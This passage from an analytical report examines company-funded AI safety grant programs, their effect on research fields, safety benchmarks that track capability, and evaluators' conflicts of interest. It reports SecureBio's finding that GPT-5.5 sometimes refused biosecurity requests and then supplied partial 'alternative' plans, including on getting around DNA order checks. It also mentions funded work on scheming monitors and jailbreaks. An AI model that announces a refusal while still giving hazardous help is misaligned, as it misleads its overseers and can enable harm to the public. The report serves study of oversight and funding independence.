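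The evidence is better for interpretability, and comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes mostly small grants to reduce catastrophic risks. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund recommended $6.3 million in grants over 11 months. Zhang explained that the fund's managers had become stricter about proposals in mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of how a model's parts produce its behavior, because other organizations were now funding and hiring in the field. The managers read hundreds of applications, so their impression is some evidence that the field had grown. But it also counts against the idea that the Fast Grants caused the growth, because the managers had noticed it before OpenAI planned to pay most of its winners.

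Weak-to-strong generalization certainly grew, since it barely existed under that name before OpenAI's paper of December 2023, but it remained a small field.

### How the sums compare

The Long-Term Future Fund was spending faster before the companies' programs began. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that it had recommended $13.0 million in grants over the previous 16 months. Later, Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, $12 million to make its own grants, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*.

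| Program | Amount | When | Main research interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's deep learning program | $15.7 million | Before the Fast Grants | Interpretability, human feedback, honesty |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $13.0 million recommended | January 2022 to April 2023 | Mixed, including work outside AI |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $6.3 million recommended | May 2023 to March 2024 | Mixed, with a lot of interpretability |
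| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | Announced October 2023 | Evaluations and red teaming |
| Fast Grants | $10 million | Announced December 2023 | Weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability, scalable oversight |
| FAR.AI's grant program | $12 million | After the Fast Grants | Known grants mostly on robustness |

Transformer estimated that in 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit paid out about 40% as much in Fast Grants as Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight, and the whole program may have paid more. A new funder of that size could plausibly change what a small field works on. But Eric Schmidt probably supplied about half of the Fast Grants, and several philanthropic donors contributed to the AI Safety Fund, so not all of this money came from companies.

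Many of the institutions OpenAI funded had received alignment funding before. Seven of the 13 that its nonprofit paid in 2024 had researchers on Open Philanthropy's earlier list: Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan, Princeton, Stanford, the University of Texas at Austin, and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. OpenAI may have paid different people there. Harvard was not on that list, but *Longtermism Fund* (2023) records a $110,000 grant for interpretability there in August 2023, months before OpenAI chose to support Kenneth Li's work at the university.

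The charities sometimes funded the same subjects as OpenAI at about the same time. According to Zhang, the Long-Term Future Fund gave the researcher Egg Syntax $55,000 in March 2024 to study how much language models can infer about their users. That is close to the question behind the Harvard dashboard. The fund also backed experiments on debate. Without the Fast Grants, other people would still have done some of this research.

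FAR.AI's program has since supported two lines of work that OpenAI had funded. *Grantmaking* lists a project by Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley that uses weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of superhuman AI systems in games such as chess and Go. It also lists work on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) by Ashwinee Panda, a coauthor of the Princeton robustness paper. OpenAI may have made these topics respectable enough for a charity to adopt, or both funders may have recognized the same good ideas.

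The companies made the field less dependent on a single donor, Open Philanthropy. It supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, according to *Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), and also ran its own programs. Researchers it had turned down now had somewhere else to apply, although they would often have proposed the same kinds of research.

### Where the grants may have mattered

The grants are most likely to have mattered in fields with few researchers. A third of OpenAI's $10 million would have paid for 22 one-year student fellowships in weak-to-strong generalization, while the highest estimate of the number of people working on the topic full time in 2025 is 20. OpenAI has not published how much it spent on the topic, but even half that amount would have been a lot for such a new field.

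The AI Safety Fund may have had a similar effect on tests of whether AI can help with biological weapons. It supported SecureBio's virology test and Nemesys's three papers on bacterial attacks, all published in 2025. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* found only six papers that year on weapons of mass destruction. Those six may not include all four of these, but the Fund clearly supported a noticeable share of the published work. But SecureBio had other donors and might have built its test without the Fund's money.

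In interpretability, the companies' grants were one of many sources of money, and researchers had other reasons to choose the field. Delaney and colleagues pointed out that researchers can improve interpretability methods without the largest models, and that the results are easy to publish. The Harvard group could examine Llama 2 because Meta had released it. EleutherAI used free models to repeat OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, for which OpenAI had published code. Free models and working code can lead to more projects than a grant because any number of people can use them.

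Jobs may have mattered even more than grants. The Long-Term Future Fund paid independent researchers to work on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of them to continue this work. A graduate student who sees that happen has a good reason to learn interpretability, whether or not OpenAI offers a fellowship. Companies also influence research through hiring, and their salaries probably make that influence stronger than that of either grant program.

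Much of the recent demand for evaluations comes from governments. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth over $1 million, about two-thirds of which went to testing AI models and making the results comparable. Founders Pledge paid for tests of whether models manipulate people, partly because the EU's AI Office needed them to enforce the law from August 2026. Regulators would want such tests even if the AI Safety Fund had never existed, because they have to judge models.

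Company money can also lead other funders to give less to a subject. The Long-Term Future Fund became stricter about interpretability partly to encourage research on other agendas. If charities respond this way, a company's grant increases total funding for its favored topic by less than the grant's amount, and may indirectly free up money for research the company neglected.

The best way to measure the effect of the Fast Grants would be to compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out. If both groups later wrote similar numbers of papers on OpenAI's favored topics, the money probably changed little. Even this comparison would miss the program's effect on people who became interested in a topic while writing an unsuccessful proposal. OpenAI could arrange such a study with the applicants' consent, but there is no sign that it has.

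### Do companies neglect theory and small models?

Soon after the AI Safety Fund's launch, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a charitable funder, made a more specific complaint in *The case for independent AI safety funding*. It criticized the companies' incentives and also argued that companies prefer research suited to their strengths, such as scalable oversight with large models, dangerous-capability evaluations, and some kinds of interpretability. In its view, they largely neglect alignment theory, adversarial robustness, and mechanistic interpretability on small models, which it described as building blocks for new areas of safety research. It thought universities and small nonprofits were better at exploring new methods, some of which companies later adopt.

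Companies can reasonably focus on the research they are good at, since hardly anyone else can experiment on the largest models. The complaint about this focus is stronger if they also steer outside researchers toward the same work.

The AI Safety Fund mostly fits this description. It concentrated on evaluations, and in most of its calls the rule on deployed models excluded research on small stand-in models and most theoretical work. But it also funded some research of kinds the companies had not been publishing. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the three companies on the safety of interactions between AI systems, or on controlling models that might be misaligned. Two of the 11 second-round grants went to research on groups of AI agents, and Apollo's monitors for scheming are close to research on control.

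The description fits the Fast Grants less well. OpenAI named adversarial robustness in its call and supported the Princeton work on it. EleutherAI's main student model had eight billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund also thought companies favored established researchers over newcomers, but OpenAI explicitly invited people who had never worked on alignment. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's criticism may predate the Fast Grants, since it mentioned only the AI Safety Fund.

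The complaint about theory is the hardest to answer. Lang and colleagues used a Fast Grant to help them prove theorems about learning from bad labels, but they were studying a training method, not how powerful agents in general would behave. None of the six known grants went to alignment theory of the latter kind. Companies later helped pay for complexity theory and economics through the Alignment Project, but AISI had chosen the subjects. Companies were evidently willing to fund theorists, but theorists did better when someone other than the companies wrote the call for proposals.

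Charities didn't spend much on theory either. The Long-Term Future Fund gave John Wentworth $200,000, its largest grant to a named individual in those 11 months, for work on "natural abstractions," the idea that very different minds would form many of the same concepts. But the fund paid about $1.5 million, over a quarter of its spending, to people working partly or wholly on interpretability, by a rough count of the grants Zhang listed. Theorists have few experiments to show funders, and outsiders find it hard to judge which theoretical ideas are promising.

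### Do measurable topics improve safety or general capability?

Funders and researchers like problems with clear scores because they can see whether a new method beats an old one. But a score can also rise simply because models are getting smarter. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how often this happens. Its title refers to presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety.

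They followed the same procedure for each safety benchmark:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as math, medical questions and common sense.
2. They put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted sum of the 12 tests on which the models differed most. This sum, the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They scored the models on the safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher number always meant safer.
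4. They calculated the correlation between the models' rankings by capability and by safety.

For each model, the calculation in the second step is:

capabilities score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₂s₁₂

Here s₁ to s₁₂ are the model's scaled test scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights. A correlation of 100% means that the smartest model was also the safest, the second smartest was the second safest, and so on. At −100%, the order is reversed. Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to ability may be little more than another test of ability. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

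| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
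| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks were largely tests of general capability. The results look bad for scalable oversight, one of OpenAI's three favorite topics, but they aren't conclusive. QuALITY and GPQA are sets of hard questions for oversight experiments, in which researchers are supposed to keep the models the same. A smarter model will get more questions right on its own, but that doesn't tell us whether debate helps. Ren and colleagues replied that such rules are easy to ignore, and that researchers often do so once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a better reason to enforce the rules than to abandon scalable oversight.

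They did not test PGR, the main measure of weak-to-strong generalization. PGR probably doesn't just measure capability, since larger student models scored worse on it in OpenAI's chess experiments. They also left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their correlations don't show whether a tool such as a lie detector works.

In the AI Safety Fund's research, by contrast, smarter models look less safe on tests of weapons knowledge, so a company cannot claim progress just by building a bigger one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the related point that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it is capable of harm that GPT-2 was not. A test like SecureBio's can warn people about this, but it doesn't make the model safer unless someone acts on the result.

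One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the study, objected that correlation was the wrong measure. Suppose the weakest model scores 80% on a safety test and the strongest scores 81%, with all the others in order between them. The correlation is perfect, yet making a model more capable could improve its safety score by almost nothing. The reader suggested measuring how steeply the safety score rises with capability. One of the study's authors replied that they had not thought closely about this choice and had mainly wanted a standard measure for all the benchmarks. The objection is right about individual tests, though some of the highly correlated ones, including TruthfulQA, also rose steeply.

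Later studies have supported the general warning but also complicated it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to one another. For example, a question in one popular bias test says that Maria and John go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might answer "John" because of prejudice or because it reasons badly. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse harmless ones, did measure something separate. But safety tests with the same label often ranked models differently, so a funder should not treat a gain on one as progress on the whole subject.

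The choice of models and scoring rule can also change the answer. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied tests of AI agents, including one in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The models' accuracy across unsafe and harmless records had a correlation of 0.71 with their general knowledge. For harmless records alone, the correlation was 0.16, but it had been 0.85 when the researchers tried just nine models. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, so their results should be steadier, but small differences between benchmarks probably mean little.

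Ren and colleagues went further and called alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research on machine learning. If they were right, OpenAI and the AI Safety Fund lost little by leaving it out. They showed that plausible verbal arguments often fail to predict which safety benchmarks correlate with capability. This is a fair criticism of people who choose experiments based on such arguments, but it doesn't show that theory is useless for problems nobody can yet measure. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which helped develop SecureBio's virology test, so they had their own stake in measurable research.

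They also blamed grant programs for part of the problem, because researchers can describe ordinary capability work as safety research to win money. OpenAI's large grants and open invitation to newcomers gave researchers a strong reason to do this. If some winners relabeled existing projects, the number of alignment papers would rise without any change in what people were studying. A funder can make relabeling harder by asking applicants to show that their method improves safety while the model's general ability stays the same.

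## What conflicts of interest did critics raise, and how strong are the replies?

Most critics of company funding worry about the funders, though researchers can also mislead a funder by relabeling their work. OpenAI and the companies behind the AI Safety Fund earn money from AI models, and they were paying people to look for problems in such models. Few critics have written about either program specifically. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund and the technology news site Gizmodo both criticized the AI Safety Fund by name soon after its launch. Others wrote about a different set of OpenAI grants, about Eric Schmidt, or about company money in research generally, and some of their arguments fit these two programs better than others.

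### Choosing the questions

In *The case for independent AI safety funding*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund argues that companies have a reason to develop AI quickly for their investors' benefit, so when they pay for safety research, they will tend to prefer solutions that also improve their finances. In a competitive market, they may play down catastrophic risks or overrate their ability to control them. The fund also mentions regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. For example, a large AI company might favor mandatory safety tests that a small competitor could not afford.

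These conflicts can distort research even if nobody falsifies a result. Suppose a company receives ten good proposals, five that could make its models safer to sell and five that could show it should not sell them at all. If it funds only the first five, every paper may be honest and careful, but readers will get a lopsided picture of the problem. Peer reviewers can't correct this, because they only see research that gets funded.

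The argument is plausible, but it rests on incentives alone. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund did not point to any good proposal that a company had turned down. The fund also had its own incentive, because it raises money from donors who might have thought safety research no longer needed their money once the companies had put up $10 million. Its case still deserves consideration, but it is best read as a fundraising appeal as well as an analysis.

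The companies' defenders can reply that Open Philanthropy had no AI product to sell and funded many of the same topics. The AI Safety Fund also paid for tests that could embarrass its own backers, which is hard to explain if the companies only wanted reassuring research. The charge is more convincing about what both programs left out, because neither invited research on whether companies should build potentially dangerous models at all. Dangerous-capability tests presuppose that a company will build a model and then check it.

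### Keeping a funder happy

A researcher who hopes for another grant may soften a criticism without being asked. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) found that 58% of the AI ethics faculty they studied looked to large technology companies for money. They argued that such researchers face pressure to make their work more agreeable to the companies, and compared this with the tobacco industry's influence on universities.

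The researchers wrote before either grant program existed, and they counted financial ties rather than biased conclusions. One of their analyses included anyone who had ever worked for one of the companies or had received company money for part of their graduate education. By this definition, someone who took a summer job at Google ten years ago has a tie, but may feel no pressure. Because the companies were putting more money into AI of every kind, the researchers also compared ethics faculty with other AI faculty.

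SecureBio is a more direct test case because it evaluates OpenAI's models and has received money connected with OpenAI. The AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI helps fund, supported SecureBio's virology test and later gave it a second grant. OpenAI has also paid for at least one evaluation of its own models. In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million, more than the entire Fast Grants budget.

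The largest grant pays for detecting new pathogens, not for testing models. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* explains that the money is for its Detection division, which sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. Because the division does not decide in advance which pathogens to look for, it could notice an engineered one that no one has listed. It plans to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three, and to collect swabs in three more cities.

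SecureBio would have good reason to want the OpenAI Foundation to renew its grant. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records a 2024 grant of $4 million over three years. SecureBio's plans for the OpenAI Foundation's money cover about one year, so the new grant is worth roughly 13 times as much per year as Open Philanthropy's.

SecureBio and the Foundation tried to keep the money away from the evaluators. Only Detection can spend it, from a separate account. The AI division, which tests models, has its own leaders and budget, and Detection staff do not review its reports before publication. The grant places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio can say or publish.

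The evaluators also have rules for dealing with AI companies. In its published principles, SecureBio promises to disclose whether a company paid for an evaluation and never to accept payment that depends on the result. A company can read a report before publication and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but it has no right to remove unfavorable findings. SecureBio also keeps some test questions private so it can check whether a company's model does suspiciously well on the others. Apollo Research, a grantee, describes its policies in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

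SecureBio's rules were tested in April 2026, when its evaluators had a week to examine OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. The Foundation had not yet decided on the grant, and the AI division's leaders knew about it. SecureBio still published the awkward finding that the model sometimes said it could not help and then helped. When asked for a plan to redesign a protein, the model refused at some point in every attempt, but in many attempts it went on to offer an "alternative" plan that met much of the original request. It fully or partly refused 23% of the problems about getting around DNA order checks, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer to them.

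The Foundation still approved the grant, which is good evidence against the crudest version of the charge, that SecureBio would hide a bad result or that OpenAI's foundation would punish it for publishing one.

It is weaker evidence against a subtler version of the concern. The head of Detection later described the model's safeguards as illusory on the benchmarks where this happened. The evaluation's opening summary is much gentler. It describes the model as having "relatively robust refusals" and omits that some refusals contained partial solutions, which the evaluation reports only further down. This wording is defensible, since OpenAI had turned off the separate filters that would also protect the public, and the evaluators had not systematically tried to trick the model. But outsiders can't tell whether SecureBio would have written the same summary about a company whose foundation was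 not considering a grant.

SecureBio continued to report problems with OpenAI's models. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* noted that a later model, without its outer safeguards, occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of which viral mutations could help cause a pandemic.

The head of Detection still worries that SecureBio could gradually become more lenient toward OpenAI without anyone asking it to or noticing. If anyone uses the grant to pressure the evaluators, the head of Detection has promised to say so publicly and to resign if necessary. The largest worry about this particular grant is that OpenAI could use its foundation's generosity as political cover when people demand more expensive precautions. AI companies might also take more risks because they expect outbreak detection to improve, although the head of Detection thinks this effect is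 small compared with the legal and reputational pressure on them.

Access may be a bigger problem than money. Companies decide who can test an unreleased model, for how long, and with which safeguards turned off, so a harsh evaluator might not be invited back. Refusing the Foundation's grant would not have removed this incentive to be lenient. The head of Detection considers it by far the worst incentive in model evaluation and wants governments to require companies to admit evaluators.

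One critic of the grant argued that several years of funding would have been a better sign of good faith, because SecureBio would not have needed to please OpenAI again so soon. SecureBio had asked for only one year, and its head of Detection conceded that this may have been a mistake.

The separation between the two divisions protects the evaluators from the influence of the largest sum, but not from smaller payments that go directly to the people who judge OpenAI's products. OpenAI paid for the GPT-5.5 evaluation, and the AI Safety Fund's grants were also for testing models. SecureBio's main protections against the influence of these payments are disclosure and its rule against payment that depends on results, but neither would prevent the gradual drift that worries the head of Detection.

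### "Grantwashing"

A company can also benefit from a grant even if the recipients never soften their work, as long as the grant makes the company look responsible and the research is too weak to cause trouble. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) use "grantwashing" to mean giving a small sum to research that is bound to fail because the company withholds what the researchers need. They were writing about OpenAI's offer in December 2025 of up to $2 million for studies of AI and mental health. OpenAI made the offer a week after its lawyers argued that it was not to blame for the suicide of a California teenager who had used ChatGPT.

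OpenAI offered researchers between $5,000 and $100,000 each. The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918, so OpenAI's largest grant was less than a sixth of that and its smallest less than 1%. Matias and Epps didn't say how many years either figure covers, so the comparison is rough. They argued that good research on mental health needs large samples, access to patients, and support for participants who may be at risk. A study that can't afford these things will probably be inconclusive, and a company can then present the question as unsettled.

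They also complained that OpenAI was withholding data. The company has records of how people use ChatGPT and has reportedly developed ways to identify users in distress. Giving outside researchers secure access to these records could help them more than a slightly larger grant. Without that access, they have to recruit volunteers and ask them what they remember.

Matias and Epps thought the grants could harm the scientists who accepted them. In their research, they found that grieving families refused to talk to scientists who took money from the companies the families blamed. A court or a legislature might also discount such a scientist's testimony. They cited as a precedent the grants of $50,000 that Meta offered six scientists in 2019 to study Instagram and well-being. According to a court ruling, Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing the company's own researchers to change their work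 in order to limit Meta's legal liability.

The argument about size does not apply as well to the Fast Grants. The smallest ordinary Fast Grant was $100,000, as much as OpenAI's largest mental-health grant, and OpenAI paid Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley $950,000 each in 2024. The average Fast Grant was probably about $200,000. That is well below the federal median, but much of this research is cheap. A theorist needs little more than a salary, and EleutherAI could study labeling budgets with small public models, whereas a psychologist may have to follow hundreds of patients for years. The AI Safety Fund's second-round grants averaged over $454,000, about 70% of the federal median.

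The complaint about withheld resources carries over better. OpenAI kept its reward modeling data and its largest models from outside researchers. It had a commercial reason to withhold both, and probably a safety reason to withhold the models, but the researchers lacked access either way.

Matias and Epps proposed that AI companies commit 3–5% of their annual research budgets to independent safety science. The idea comes from Alondra Nelson, who took it from the Human Genome Project's spending on ethical, legal and social questions. A $10 million program would be 3–5% of a research budget of $200 million to $333 million. OpenAI's budget was surely much larger, since Microsoft had already invested billions in the company, and Schmidt probably paid for about half of the program. The proposal's requirement that the science be independent matters at least as much as the percentage, because if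 OpenAI gave away 5% of its research budget and chose all the recipients, it would have far more influence over the field than it has now.

Gizmodo made a similar charge about the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. It called the $10 million "paltry" and pointed out that Amazon had recently put $4 billion into Anthropic, 400 times as much. It concluded that the Fund was a way for the companies to carry on as before. The comparison shows how low a priority outside safety research was, but Gizmodo was wrong to expect the Fund to rely on the companies' existing teams. The Fund went on to pay outside groups.

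The more serious accusation is that this sort of funding delays regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that an industry facing regulation gains by confusing the evidence about risk, because doubt is a reason to wait. One of its examples is an article on AI policy in which five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies, but that was the authors' failure and has little to do with grants. The AI Safety Fund's best-known result also counts against the accusation, since SecureBio's virology test gave regulators more reason to worry.

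If the two programs delayed any rules, they probably did so by making the companies look responsible. The Forum presented the AI Safety Fund as fulfilling a White House commitment while the administration was still considering binding legislation. Congress passed no law, but it had many other reasons not to, and there is no sign that either program changed a lawmaker's mind.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

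Schmidt's and Tallinn's contributions may not be an independent check on the companies, because both donors had invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led its $124 million funding round, and Schmidt took part (Anthropic, 2021). Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion after its first week on the stock market in November 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). It is unclear how much of the company Tallinn and Schmidt still own, but even a thousandth of it would be worth about $1.6 billion, roughly 160 times the AI Safety Fund's original budget.

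On 29 February 2024, eleven days after applications for the Fast Grants closed, Metz (2024) reported in *Microsoft, ex-Google CEO back startup that aims to make AI systems work* that Schmidt had also backed Synth Labs, a company that aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Synth Labs could profit from methods that Fast Grant winners published, but so could any of its competitors, which makes this a weak reason to suspect the grants.

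Winters (2022) raised a broader concern in *Playing Both Sides* more than a year before either program began. The piece, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, pointed out that Schmidt chaired a government commission on AI while holding many investments in the industry, including one in a company that makes military AI. The commission recommended a large increase in federal AI spending. Schmidt had given it a 38-page disclosure of his financial interests, which the government refused to release. Winters did not discuss research grants, but the case shows that Schmidt's investments and public role had already overlapped.

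The simplest form of this charge has good replies. OpenAI chose the winners of the Fast Grants, Meridian ran the AI Safety Fund's first round, and there is no sign that either donor picked projects. Their interests also conflicted. Schmidt's funding of OpenAI's program helped a competitor of both Anthropic and Google.

The charge is harder to answer when it concerns the industry as a whole, because almost any investor in AI would lose money if governments stopped companies from building more powerful models. Some supporters of a pause have suggested that such investments help explain why their work attracts so little funding. This is possible, but someone who believes that careful companies can make AI safe might invest in one and donate to technical safety research without either decision causing the other. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know what these donors would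 fund if they sold their shares.

### What sponsorship does to results

Medical researchers have spent decades measuring what the critics of AI funding mostly have to infer. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. In their main results, a risk ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in industry-sponsored studies:

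| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favor the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favor the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Results on harms favor the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | Not given |

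If half of the independent studies favored a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did. For conclusions, the figure would be 67%. The evidence on harms comes from only four papers, too few to show anything either way.

Lundh and colleagues could not attribute the difference to sloppy methods. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The bias must therefore come from something the checks don't measure. A company could, for example, compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's, which would make a favorable result likely even if the trial were carefully run. Researchers may also report the numbers accurately but describe them too favorably, as the last row of the table suggests.

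The size of the effect varies by field. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a study of nutrition research in which papers fully funded by industry were seven times as likely to reach favorable conclusions. It argues that research on language technology is vulnerable too, because universities increasingly depend on companies for data and computing power. In *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews* (2019), Hansen, Lundh and colleagues were uncertain whether such conflicts affect the results of reviews that pool earlier medical studies, but they still advised readers to be skeptical of conflicted reviewers' conclusions.

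Nobody appears to have done the equivalent study for AI safety. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) comes closest, but it covers AI research in general. It found that papers funded by large technology companies received more citations than other papers, were more insular in what they cited, and relied more on recent work. This could mean that company money concentrates attention on a narrow set of fashionable topics, or that companies fund researchers who were already successful. The study doesn't show that the papers' findings favor the companies.

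The medical comparison fits the AI Safety Fund better than the Fast Grants. A drug trial tests the sponsor's own product, and a good result helps to sell it. Many of the AI Safety Fund's grantees similarly test models that its backers sell, and like drug researchers they have to make judgment calls, such as how hard to push a model for dangerous information and how alarming to make the summary. Most of the known Fast Grants research tested methods on public models. OpenAI had little stake in how a theorem about weak supervision came out, and EleutherAI was free to report that training with OpenAI's confidence loss had not helped.

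Even for the AI Safety Fund, it is hard to tell which results favor the sponsor, whereas drug companies usually know exactly which result they want. When a model outscores virologists, its maker looks both dangerous and impressive. The four companies behind the Fund also compete with one another, so a bad result for Google may benefit OpenAI.

A better study for AI would compare how often evaluators criticize companies that pay them and companies that don't, using the same tests on all the models. Researchers could start with SecureBio's reports, since it has tested models from many developers. There are still too few reports for a convincing result, and because companies control access, the evaluators may have seen some models with more of their safeguards in place than others.

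### The case for taking the money

Much of this research might not have happened without the companies. The head of SecureBio Detection estimated that refusing money connected with OpenAI would have delayed the division's plans by about six months. If SecureBio had also refused money from Anthropic's employees and from Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, it would have had great difficulty raising enough and would probably have had to shrink or take on work it considered less valuable. These estimates come from someone who had decided to accept the grant, but few donors seem likely to pay $17.2 million for wastewater sequencing.

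The argument is weaker for projects that charities were already willing to support. For instance, Open Philanthropy also helped fund EleutherAI's study of labeling budgets, so refusing OpenAI's money might only have made the study smaller.

Companies can also supply models and expertise that other funders can't. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a forum post, gives the example of OpenAI letting some university researchers fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, when it offered this only as an experiment. Such access lets researchers test whether a user could train away a model's safeguards, which they can't do through an ordinary chat window. But a company could share its models and expertise with outside researchers while leaving someone else to choose and pay them.

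The companies' defenders can also point out that independent charities have conflicts of their own. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook cofounder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, invested in the same Anthropic funding round as Schmidt and Tallinn. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous newsletter article, adds that Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the charity, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. The writer found no evidence that this had influenced a grant. The article is careless with some figures, giving the same total for the charity's AI safety grants since 2017 and for all its grants since 2011, but Karnofsky's job and marriage are public knowledge.

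The newsletter also describes SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices. Tallinn, one of Anthropic's earliest investors, is SaferAI's main funder, and Anthropic consistently comes first in its ratings. Anthropic may deserve to come first, and SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, which suggests that it isn't simply flattering the company. But people would object if Anthropic paid for the ratings itself, and it isn't obvious why funding from an early investor should concern them much less.

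These examples show that replacing company money with charitable money would not remove every conflict, though the companies' conflicts still matter. A charity whose donor owns Anthropic shares has an indirect interest in Anthropic's success, but its staff don't have to explain a bad test result to their own sales department. The best protection is probably several funders with different interests, so that a researcher disliked by one can go to another. The two programs helped with this by adding new sources of money, provided that charities did not withdraw as a result.

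### The AI Safety Fund's independence after Meridian

The AI Safety Fund told applicants in 2024 that it was "independent of its funders." The claim had a fairly good basis, because Meridian, which handled the applications, had no AI products.

The Forum can't offer the same assurance. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, all of whom work for member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The Forum, which now runs the Fund, therefore answers to employees of the companies whose models its grantees test. Four of the six have titles in policy or global affairs, and part of some board members' work is to represent their companies to governments.

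According to the same report, the Forum awarded the second round of grants in November 2025. This makes the Forum responsible for the decision, even if Meridian's reviewers had already ranked the proposals. The 11 winners shared more than $5.2 million, compared with $4 million for 12 recipients in the first round, under Meridian. According to the report, the Fund totals $12 million, so the Forum has at most about $2.8 million left to award, and less if running costs came out of the same money.

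Apollo Research's monitors for scheming and the University of Illinois's cybersecurity tests could both produce embarrassing results, which suggests that the winners were not chosen to protect the companies. The board's members also work for competing companies, which have less reason to protect one another's products than their own. But these companies share an interest in avoiding findings that would lead to expensive regulation for all of them, and their rivalry would not be a safeguard in those cases.

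The move means that the Forum can no longer say the Fund is independent of its funders. It can still say that it pays for independent research, because grantees may be free to publish whatever they find. The Fund's loss of independence matters most for the remaining money, which the Forum's staff could award by inviting researchers they already like. The Forum could easily repair some of the damage by naming its reviewers and letting people from outside the member companies make the final decisions about awards and any delay in publishing results.
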